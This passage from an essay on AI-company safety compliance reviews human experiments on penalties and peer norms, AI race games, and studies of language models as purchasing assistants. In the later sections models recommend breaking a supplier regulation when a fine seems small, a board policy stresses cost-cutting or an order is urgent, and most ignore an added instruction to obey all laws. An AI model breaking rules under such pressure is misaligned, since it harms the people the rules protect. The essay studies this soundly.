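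Ambiguity and bad examples changed different beliefs. The yellow light mainly weakened the injunctive norm. On a four-point scale of social appropriateness, moving at nine seconds scored 1.8 when the light was red and 2.5 when it was yellow. Seeing someone break the rule had little effect on these ratings but lowered expectations that others would follow it. In this task, removing the ambiguity would have raised compliance at least as much as hiding a violator. Vague wording in a safety framework, such as the "may consider" clauses that Stelling and colleagues found, resembles the yellow light.

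*Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) found that people were less likely to follow a rule after seeing one peer break it. Whether the violator belonged to their own group made no reliable difference, although the researchers had expected people to copy a member of their own group more than an outsider. The 7,033 participants moved a circle up a Y-shaped path where one branch paid $1 and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the branch that paid less. Before choosing, each participant watched seven peers. Compliance was 60.2% when all seven obeyed and 54.5% when one did not.

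The groups in that experiment were artificial, based on which colours people saw in a photograph of a dress. But in a pilot, people favoured their own group about as much as Democrats and Republicans favoured theirs. The rule was morally neutral, and Bicchieri and colleagues think group membership might matter more where breaking a rule offends people's values.

The asymmetry is a problem for policies that rely on good examples. Suppose a regulator publishes a list showing that five AI companies ran all their tests and one did not. If managers reacted like the participants in these experiments, the list would lower compliance, because the one failure would influence them more than the five successes. Listing only the successes would avoid this but would probably do little to raise compliance.

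Good examples should have more effect where people underestimate compliance. The traffic-light participants did not underestimate it, but AI companies see little of each other's testing and may well be too pessimistic. If a developer thought that hardly any rival ran the full tests, proof that most of them did would correct that belief. On the figures above, that change in belief corresponds to a rise in compliance from 29% to 56%.

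Good examples may also work better between people who feel close to one another. Bicchieri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants could give to a charity or take from it. Participants were influenced by both good and bad examples from socially close peers, but only by bad examples from distant ones. A pledge among researchers who used to work together might therefore have more influence than the same pledge from an unfamiliar company, although participants in these experiments had no business interests at stake.

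### When a fine makes things worse

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*. In 1998 they recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child they collected ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine without explanation. Averaging the published figures gives the number of late arrivals per centre each week:

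| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness roughly doubled after centres introduced a fine, and it stayed high after they removed it. The study covered few centres, but lateness rose in all six that introduced the fine. Staff saw every late parent, so weak detection cannot explain the result. The fine was certain and small. It was well below the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking and about what a babysitter charged for half an hour.

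The usual interpretation is crowding out. Parents had felt a duty not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not require a change of motive. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was a small charge, and they would still have known this after the fine was removed.

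If that is right, the fine lowered the penalty that parents expected, and the most famous case against deterrence is partly an example of deterrence. Lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, which could mean that parents were testing whether anything worse would follow, or that they noticed others had started to come late. Gneezy and Rustichini did not measure what parents believed, so their data can't show which explanation is right. A legal cap on fines could have a similar effect on AI companies if they had previously feared something much worse than the cap.

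The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine had the opposite experience when it began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40%. The town had consulted parents about the scheme and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

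Asnières is a useful test because its norm was already strong. Deschamps and Pénin estimate that parents were late for only 0.6% of collections, compared with roughly 5% in the Haifa centres that later introduced the fine. If any small charge were enough to destroy parents' sense of duty, it could have done more damage in Asnières. But the town had no comparison group, so something else may have reduced lateness that year. The scheme's features also took effect together, so the consultation may have preserved the norm, or the threat of exclusion may have kept parents from concluding that a fine was the worst they faced.

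A survey failed to reproduce the Haifa result. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to online participants and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness participants anticipated, and the survey found no sign of the shift in moral judgement that crowding out requires. People may not predict their own lateness well, so the survey is weaker evidence than a record of actual arrivals, but it still counts against treating the Haifa result as a general law about small fines.

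Other experiments suggest that how a penalty comes about matters as well as its size. Hoeft and colleagues cite Tyran and Feld (2006), among others, as evidence that sanctions coordinate people's behaviour better when those people have voted for them. They also cite findings that punishment works better in public than in private, and that it has little effect when it fails to communicate a norm. These findings fit the difference between the notice on a board in Haifa and the working group that included parents in Asnières.

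Official penalties can also affect how peers penalize each other. In an experiment by Kube and Traxler that Hoeft and colleagues mention, official sanctions crowded out informal enforcement. In another, by Engel and Kurschilgen, a legal framing made informal sanctions more effective. A fine for skipping safety tests might lead researchers at other AI companies to think that criticism is no longer their job, or it might give them a stronger justification for criticizing.

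### How a legal limit changes approval

A law can change what people approve of even without a large penalty. This is hard to prove by comparing places with and without a law, because countries tend to ban what their citizens already dislike. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) avoided this problem by comparing how people judge behaviour just below and just above a legal limit. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 69, so if people judge it much more harshly where the limit is 70, the law is the likely reason.

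Participants read short stories about people whose behaviour was just within or just over a legal limit. Most participants earned money if they correctly judged how others would rate the behaviour, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). When a shopkeeper sold alcohol to a customer one month under 18 rather than one month over, the rating dropped by between 0.86 and 1.10, or about half the scale. The drop was similar for carrying slightly too much undeclared cash through customs. It was smaller for driving just over the alcohol limit (0.38 to 0.61) and varied widely for speeding (0.27 to 0.78).

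An invented limit had much less effect. Lane and colleagues added a second threshold to the stories, such as a petition to raise the speed limit to 75, and in most cases ratings hardly changed there, so people were not simply reacting to any threshold. The version published in 2023, with about 7,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and China, also concludes that laws can shift norms.

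The driving results suggest that a law influences norms less when people think violations are hard to measure or unintentional. Participants thought that speeding and drink-driving offences were relatively hard to measure and often unintentional, and those who held these views generally showed weaker effects. A law against exceeding a vaguely defined danger threshold would have the same weakness, because a company just over the threshold could plausibly claim that it had not known, or that nobody could tell.

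These ratings measure perceived approval, and none of the participants had to give anything up. Lane and colleagues also cite some evidence about behaviour. Funk found that turnout fell in four Swiss cantons after they abolished the legal duty to vote, although in most cases the fine for not voting had been less than a dollar. Wittlin found that a seat-belt law in one American state affected neighbouring states, where its penalties did not apply.

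Swiss citizens took their duty to vote seriously when the fine for not voting was less than a dollar, while a fine of nearly three dollars doubled lateness in Haifa. The Swiss fine was part of a law stating that citizens ought to vote, but people could easily read the Haifa notice as setting a price for being late.

### Penalties and expectations in the same task

These cases differ in too many ways to show which driver is stronger. The last experiment by Gächter and colleagues comes closer, because it added penalties to the traffic-light task. It had four versions, with about 500 people in each. In the first, 55% waited. In the second, jumping the light also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and 61% waited. The other two versions kept the donation rule and added a chance of losing all earnings from the task as punishment. When that chance was 10%, 62% waited, and when it was 90%,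 78% did.

Becker's arithmetic explains much of this. A participant in this task could keep roughly 16 units by jumping and 7 by waiting, so jumping gains 9 units and puts 16 at risk. The expected penalty is 1.6 units at a 10% chance of punishment and 14.4 at 90%, and it exceeds the gain only when the chance is above 56%. By this calculation, the 10% chance should have had no effect, as was the case, but the 90% chance should have stopped everyone, and 22% still jumped. Some may have been gambling, and others may have thought that most people were jumping too.

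The weak penalty, a 10% chance of losing everything, caused no visible change in compliance, whereas a small fine in Haifa doubled the number of violations. This counts against the idea that weak penalties generally crowd out norms, although participants in this experiment knew the exact consequences from the start, so they could not learn anything from the penalty.

Gächter and colleagues compare these effects with those of social expectations. The expectation figures below combine two experiments that had neither a penalty nor a donation, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.

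| What changed | Share who waited | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping costs a charity $1 | 55% to 61% | +7 |
| Chance of punishment from none to 10% | 61% to 62% | 0 |
| Chance of punishment from 10% to 90% | 62% to 78% | +16 |
| Others who disapprove, from under 20% to over 80% | 40% to 60% | +20 |
| Others who comply, from under 20% to over 80% | 36% to 60% | +23 |

Showing people real peers gave a similar range, about 24 points. From these figures, Gächter and colleagues conclude that incentives had a smaller effect than social expectations.

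The conclusion needs some care because the experiments were not preregistered and nearly all the participants were American online workers. The experiments also compared a nearly complete reversal of beliefs with a particular pair of penalties. Beliefs about compliance and the chance of punishment each moved by about 80 points. On average, compliance changed by roughly 3 points for every 10-point change in beliefs and 2 points for every 10-point change in the chance of punishment. A larger penalty or a rule that cost less to follow could reverse this small difference. The average for punishment is also misleading if most of the effect comes near the chance of punishment at which jumping stops being profitable.

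Compliance in the basic task started at about 55%. Believing that nearly everyone else waited would raise it by 5 points, to 60%, while believing that hardly anyone did would lower it to 36%. The strong penalty raised compliance by 16 points from a starting level that was already higher. Sanctions were therefore better at raising compliance above its ordinary level, while beliefs about peers had more power to lower it.

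Sanctions were the main driver of compliance when punishment was likely and the penalty exceeded what the rule-breaker stood to gain. When punishment was unlikely, the penalty had no added effect, and most people who complied did so out of respect for the rule or because they expected others to comply. Whether a small, certain fine improved or worsened compliance depended on how people interpreted it, which is why fining late parents could have opposite effects in Haifa and Asnières.

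The strong penalty also made people less dependent on their peers. In separate groups of about 155 people, the share who would wait whatever others did or thought was roughly 27% in the basic task, 39% with the donation, 41% with the weak penalty and 57% with the strong penalty. Likewise, in the five-company example, a higher expected penalty let each company tolerate more rivals skipping. A regulator would need to catch most breaches for a penalty of the same relative size to have this effect. If it caught only a few, it would need to impose a much larger penalty.

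## AI race games with people and with language models

Participants in the traffic-light experiments lost nothing when somebody else jumped the light, but an AI company's rival may reach customers first by cutting its testing short. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built this competitive pressure into an experiment with people, giving participants a financial reason to care what a rival did, on top of any social reason. This brings the experiment closer to the AI industry, but it also makes it harder to tell whether participants are following a norm or responding to competition.

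### A race between two people

The experiment follows the same basic design as Han's formal models of an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them at random and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company racing one other company towards "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same moment between Safe development, which moved their company forward by one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by one and a half. Each round also paid a little money, in units worth two pence:

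| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe pays more in both columns, so nobody had a short-term reason to play Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had moved further won a prize of 100 units, or each received 50 if they tied.

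Choosing Unsafe also risked a "setback", which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, for example, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. Throughout the race, players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

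The setback is more like a product failing after launch than a fine. It has a probability and a size, like the expected penalty in Becker's rule, but no authority imposed it, no auditor checked anything, and players who chose Unsafe broke no rule. The experiment therefore leaves out any duty people may feel to obey a law, and any shame at being punished under it. Also, only players who finish first can suffer the setback, and a real regulator would be unlikely to limit penalties that way.

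### What each choice was worth

The incentives are easiest to see in a race of exactly nine rounds. The figures below are calculated from the game's rules, not taken from the experiment's results. They use the rule in the paper's supplement that tied players each receive half the prize and face their own setback risk.

Two players who always choose Safe earn 9 each from the rounds and split the prize, for a total of 59. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe earns 21.6 from the rounds and wins the 100. With a maximum risk of 60%, this player keeps the 121.6 only 40% of the time, for an average of 48.6. The other combinations work the same way:

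| Maximum risk | Always Safe, rival always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 60%, always playing Unsafe earns less than always playing Safe against a safe rival (48.6 versus 59), but five times as much against an unsafe one (27.2 versus 5.4). The better choice therefore depends on the rival, although the payoffs include nothing for approval or fitting in. At 10%, always playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. Even at 90%, a player facing an unsafe rival earns slightly more by being unsafe too.

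However, players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which made the penalty much weaker than it looks. Suppose the maximum setback risk is 60% and a player chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe. The player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of one-ninth of 60%, or 6.7%. The player's average payoff is 103 units, compared with 59 for never choosing Unsafe. The one Unsafe round adds about 51 units before accounting for the setback risk, which brings an expected loss of about 7.

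By playing a second Unsafe round, the player would gain only 1.4 more, because they are already winning, and would lose about 7 more. The setback was therefore large enough to deter a second Unsafe round against a safe rival, but far too small to deter the first. A company might face a similar choice if shortening one test by a week were enough to let it launch before its competitor.

The rival could see the Unsafe move and respond. If it also plays Unsafe once, the two tie and earn about 56 units each, but if it keeps playing Safe, it loses the race and earns 8.6. A rival with no interest in what is normal or right would therefore still gain about 47 units by copying the move.

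Playing Unsafe could even be a way to avoid risk. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe earn 6.8 each. Against such a rival, a player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in every later round earns 16.6, because they stay half a step behind, never win and so never face the setback. The number of Unsafe choices is therefore a poor measure of how much danger people were willing to accept.

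### What the participants did

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that participants' general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, would be related to how often they played Unsafe. But after the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict their choices in the race.

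This is weak evidence that penalties don't matter, because both penalties tested were too small at the margin. By the arithmetic above, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% increases the expected loss on a first Unsafe round from about 7 units to 11, while the gain stays at about 51. The experiment had no version without a setback, and none in which the expected loss from a single Unsafe round was larger than the gain.

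Participants with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. (One of the paper's figure captions reverses this difference.) The researchers added this group, and ran it on later dates, because the first participants had not behaved as their model predicted. About 69% of the group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The eight-point difference in Unsafe choices is just statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The lower expected loss may well have encouraged Unsafe play, but the different mix of participants could also have contributed.

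The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient was about 0.6, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Someone who would play Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would therefore do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to participants who had just played Safe. Those who had just played Unsafe seemed to respond more strongly to their rival's move, but the difference was not reliable.

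A different, preregistered analysis, which allows each pair of players to have its own general level of Unsafe play, gave a smaller coefficient of 0.28, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger coefficient may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, with some races more aggressive throughout, rather than a response to the latest move.

The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than the results justify. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out what participants had done in the first round. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the association was, if anything, reversed. Position in the race probably mattered, but its effect depended on what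 players had just chosen.

The researchers set the maximum risk for each group, but the rivals chose their own moves in response to everything both players had done earlier in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore warn against reading the results as the causal effect of one round on the next. Gächter and colleagues, by contrast, chose which peers each participant saw in their experiments.

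Even if the rival's move did cause the response, participants may have copied Unsafe moves because doing so was worth so much money, not because of a norm. In a survey at the end, participants reported whether their opponent's choices had affected their own and what they had expected the opponent to do. The survey had no question about what they thought other people would approve of, so it could not have measured an injunctive norm. A better test would show participants the moves of somebody in a different race. If they still copied the Unsafe moves, they could not be doing so to avoid losing the prize to that person.

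Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model to explain the results. Its players use one of four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy. Higher-earning strategies spread by imitation. Always playing Safe is never stable in this model, since a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe round. Starting with Unsafe and then copying does best when the maximum is 60%, while starting with Safe and then copying does best when it is 90%.

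The model reproduces the general pattern only with a lot of noise added. When its players reliably imitate success, it predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90%, where the real participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. To get the closest fit, the researchers had to make players imitate others almost regardless of earnings and switch strategy at random 5% of the time. The model shows that copying could sustain Unsafe play, but its fit to the data is weak evidence that copying did so among the participants.

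### Role-play with governments and AI companies

The online participants needed no knowledge of AI and chose between two buttons while playing for a prize of £2. Players have much more to think about in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI in which teams act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. The facilitators found that races between the teams were destabilising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

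These observations fit the idea that companies and governments want to restrain a race but do not trust each other to keep to an agreement. The games were not experiments in which some teams faced a system of fines and others got better information about their rivals, so they provide no estimate of how much either would change teams' behavior. The people who ran the games also chose which patterns to report.

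### Fines for language models

Researchers have also asked language models to play a person deciding whether to follow a rule. They can run thousands of trials and change one sentence of the prompt at a time, which would be hard to do with managers. The results are evidence about the models, but they do not show what people at an AI company, who have jobs and reputations to lose, would do.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants at a fictional company. Most were models that anyone can download and adapt, from developers such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. An employee asked the assistant which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. Three suppliers charged around $3,000 and delivered within three days, but had no environmental certificate. The other two had the certificate, but charged $5,200 and $5,800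 and took at least a week.

The assistant's instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, and a model counted as complying if it recommended either of the certified suppliers. The cheaper of these cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified supplier. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule. One version ordered the company to use certified suppliers, another only stated that the regulation existed, and another added that following it was not mandatory.

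They also varied the penalty. The small penalty was a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely but possible" audit, the medium was $4,800 with a "possible" audit, and the large was $7,200 with a "likely" audit. The researchers took the three phrases to mean chances of about 20%, 50% and 80%, which gives expected penalties of $480, $2,400 and $5,760. On average, breaking the rule therefore saved money under the small penalty, made no difference under the medium one and lost money under the large one.

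Averaging the published results, with equal weight for each of the twelve models, gives these rates of compliance:

| Wording of the rule | No penalty mentioned | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral report | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Explicitly optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

A small penalty reduced compliance when the rule was a command or a neutral report, and a large one restored it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with day-care centres in Haifa, where a fine seemed to turn an obligation into a price. In one test, changing "fine" to "charge" cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance under the medium penalty from 64% to 28%, so commercial wording affected at least one model.

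As in Haifa, there is another explanation. The sentence that introduced the small fine also stated that an audit was unlikely. The models had no information about enforcement before, so they may have complied less because this sentence indicated that enforcement was weak. The experiment always changed the chance of an audit and the size of the fine together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

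Under the neutral wording, the versions with a penalty also left out a remark that the regulation covered purchases from uncertified suppliers and that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of it. This omission could explain some of the fall from 70% to 45%. The text of the command stayed the same when a penalty was added, so the fall from 98% to 84% is clearer evidence of the penalty's effect.

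That smaller fall came mostly from two models, Gemini 3 Flash (100% to 34%) and Gemma 4 31B (100% to 48%). Five others fell by between 4 and 21 points, which is too little to be sure of with at most 25 trials per figure, and the remaining five always complied. Okamoto and colleagues write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, but their figures do not support this.

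When the instructions said the rule was optional, even a small penalty roughly doubled compliance. This fits the idea that fines weaken an existing sense of obligation, because here there was hardly any to weaken.

The wording of a rule could affect compliance as much as a fine. When no penalty was mentioned, Grok 4.1 Fast complied every time if the text said that the state "expects" certified suppliers, but only 8% of the time if it said that the state "recommends" them. People also took advantage of ambiguity when Molleman and colleagues added a yellow light, but their compliance fell much less.

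### News about others

Okamoto and colleagues then kept the neutral wording and had the employee add some news about the company's office in Austin. In one version, an audit had caught that office using an uncertified supplier and it had paid a $4,800 fine. In another, it had used an uncertified supplier, escaped an audit and saved about $2,400. In a third, it had used a certified supplier and passed an audit, and the legal department was happy. Compliance, again averaged across the twelve models, was as follows:

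| News about the Austin office | No penalty mentioned | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| It paid a fine | 92% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| It escaped an audit | 52% | 30% | 68% | 82% |
| It complied | 91% | 71% | 92% | 98% |

The news affected compliance most when there was no penalty or a small one. Under a small penalty, news that the other office had been fined raised compliance by about 35 points, and news that it had complied raised compliance by about 26. News that it had escaped punishment lowered compliance by about 15 points, although the fall was statistically reliable in only two models. Under a large penalty, none of the three messages changed average compliance by more than about 10 points. Gächter and colleagues likewise found that a strong penalty made people less dependent on their peers.

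Each of these messages conveyed information about enforcement as well as a peer norm. The $4,800 fine was twice the size of the small fine in the instructions, and it proved that audits happened. A model that had compared the fine with the savings could reasonably change its recommendation after learning this. The message about the office that escaped showed that breaking the rule could go unpunished. Even the message about compliance mentioned an audit, as well as the legal department's approval. A clean test of a descriptive norm would tell the model only what the other office bought.

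This may be why a good example worked so much better here than in the traffic-light experiments, where people who saw only compliant peers hardly changed their behaviour. The Austin office was also part of the same company, so its choice of supplier gave it no competitive advantage, and the news was more like hearing about a colleague than about a rival laboratory.

A separate test was closer to peer norms among companies. The instructions described one of three sources of social pressure, none of which carried its own penalty: local community groups had criticised companies that did not use certified suppliers, a business journal had named some of those companies, or a few of the company's main competitors had started to require certification. When no fine was mentioned, compliance averaged 94% with community pressure, 92% with media coverage and 80% with the industry norm, compared with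 about 70% when the instructions only reported the regulation neutrally. With neither a regulation nor social pressure, no model complied more than 8% of the time.

The industry norm matters most for AI companies, but it had the weakest effect of the three. Its wording was also the mildest, since it referred to only "a few" competitors and said that certification was "not mandatory for us", whereas the other two texts described public criticism. A message that every major competitor had adopted the rule might have ranked higher. The industry norm also did not help every model. Llama 4 Maverick complied 67% of the time under the industry norm and 96% under the ordinary regulation.

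The paper is also unclear about whether the social pressure replaced the regulation in the prompts or was added to it. One passage describes a replacement, but the account of how the researchers assembled the prompts implies that the regulation stayed. If it stayed, the industry norm added about 10 points to the regulation's effect. If it was replaced, a mild remark about competitors had a larger effect than the regulation. The published figures fit both readings, so they don't show whether norms or rules matter more.

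### Orders and deadlines

Pressure from inside the invented company could outweigh both fines and norms. Okamoto and colleagues gave the models a board policy to put cutting costs first and to ignore the regulation where the expected fine was lower than the cost of complying. Under the large penalty, the expected fine was more than twice the cost of complying, so the policy gave no reason to break the regulation. Average compliance still dropped from 92% to 29%. The models seem to have followed the general instruction to save money without applying the condition attached to it.

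A deadline had an even larger effect. When the employee said that the order was urgent and that the certified suppliers were too slow, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the small penalty with the neutral wording. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked, Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance, but the other eleven models stayed between 0% and 45%. Here the certified suppliers could not deliver in time, so a model could not both obey the rule and give the employee what they needed. A company that has announced a launch date before finishing its safety tests would face a similar conflict.

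### Whether the models understood the game

All of this assumes that a model's answer reflects some understanding of its situation. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Humans Are More Diverse* by having language models play the same two-player race that Fernández Domingos and Han, who also co-wrote this paper, had used with people. They added versions with three, four and five companies, and checked what the models understood before interpreting how the models played.

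The check used 41 short questions to test whether a model could recall the rules, work out the current state of a race from the moves so far, and calculate what a player would earn. A model could recall the rules well but track the race and calculate expected earnings poorly. For example, it might correctly state that an Unsafe move is worth one and a half steps but lose count of who is ahead. If it then plays Unsafe while behind, the move looks like a response to falling behind, but the model may not have recognized that it was behind.

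Software ran the race, so a model's arithmetic mistakes could not change the score directly, but they could change its next move and therefore the rest of the race. When Pham and colleagues gave the models correct calculations, some of the models' later choices changed. Choices could also change when the researchers altered only the required answer format. Neither the calculations nor the format should affect the choices of a player who already understands the game.

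Among the seven models tested, those with similar overall rates of Unsafe play still differed in how they responded to a rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. The researchers also described some of the imaginary executives as believing that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and others as believing that firms gain only at each other's expense. In larger races, the relationship between a model's position and its Unsafe play depended on these descriptions and on the model. The models showed no common response to competition that could be compared with the human one.

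These findings also bear on the purchasing experiment. Okamoto and colleagues recorded the models' recommendations and stated reasons, and 96% of the recommendations that broke the rule mentioned it. But a model can mention a fine without correctly comparing it with the money saved. The steady rise in compliance from small to large penalties suggests that the models used the information somehow. They might have made a rough calculation or just reacted to words such as "likely".

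In an earlier set of simulations, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play developers, regulators and users. They found the models less trusting and less cooperative than standard game theory predicts. The level of trust depended on which model they used, so even the basic result might have been different with another company's model in the same role.

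## How AI companies respond to what their rivals do

In the traffic-light experiments, one bad example was enough to make some people break a rule. It is harder to tell whether AI companies react in the same way, because there are few of them and most of their safety work is private. Showing that they follow one another requires evidence that a company can see what its rivals do about safety, that it changes its own conduct afterwards, and that it would not have made the change without them. Since 2023 AI companies have often made changes soon after a rival did, but there is much less public evidence of what they knew about each other or why they acted.

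### What companies can see of each other

AI companies watch each other's products closely. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to Patria.cz's *Altman bije na poplach*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Google's latest Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's in industry benchmarks, and Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on AI agents for health and shopping. OpenAI changed its plans within weeks of its rival's public success, but none of the postponed work was a safety step.

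Safety work is much harder to observe. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an argument for shared safety standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said there that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI has a reason to stress this because it wants common standards, but the claim is consistent with how little developers publish about their safety work. If the claim is true, OpenAI is largely guessing about what its peers do.

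If AI companies influence each other's safety work, the effect should be clearest in what they publish, such as policies, safety reports and promises, and weak in what they don't disclose, such as how long a test ran.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

The White House obtained one of the first sets of public safety promises from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, protect the weights from theft and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence.

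The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Forum membership overlaps almost completely with early signing, because all six members signed in July 2023 and only one other company, Inflection, did so. This makes it hard to tell whether members hold each other to a higher standard. The six were also among the largest developers, so they probably had bigger safety teams and more to publish before they joined the Forum or signed the commitments. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights means little for them. Members may also have earned points directly for belonging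 to the Forum, since two of the indicators concern having a forum for sharing safety information.

The Forum could have had an effect, but scores from a single date cannot show whether it did. A better study would compare each company before and after it joined, and also compare members with similar companies that did not join. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they did about each commitment, especially what they changed because of it.

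The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and a score of zero for 11 of the 16. This is what one would expect if rivals influence mainly the steps they can see. However, the scores are based on disclosure, so a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company may keep its security measures quiet to avoid helping thieves.

### The spread of safety frameworks

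The publication dates of companies' safety frameworks show the order in which companies acted, which the White House scores do not. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitment. By spring 2025, twelve companies had a framework, the same twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored.

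Imitation probably contributed, since the later companies had three examples to work from and most frameworks have the same structure of danger thresholds with matching safeguards. But several frameworks, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, appeared in the last days before the Paris summit. That rush is better explained by a deadline set with governments than by a norm spreading gradually from company to company.

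Eight signatories, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, had still not published a framework by then, and no authority could fine them for it. About half of the 17 signatories without a framework before Seoul had produced one. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave these companies suggest that they adopted the format more readily than the substance.

### Recruits and critics

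Rivals can also influence a company through the people it wants to hire. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how he tries to start what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost without fail become much more interested in the practice.

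One could check this claim by listing the practices, the dates of the refusals and the dates when rivals adopted each practice. Amodei gives no such list, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves the others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises another difficulty, which is that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice that had little to do with their decision. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice, and might adopt it because of that mistake. Their motive would also be partly commercial, since losing good researchers to a competitor costs money.

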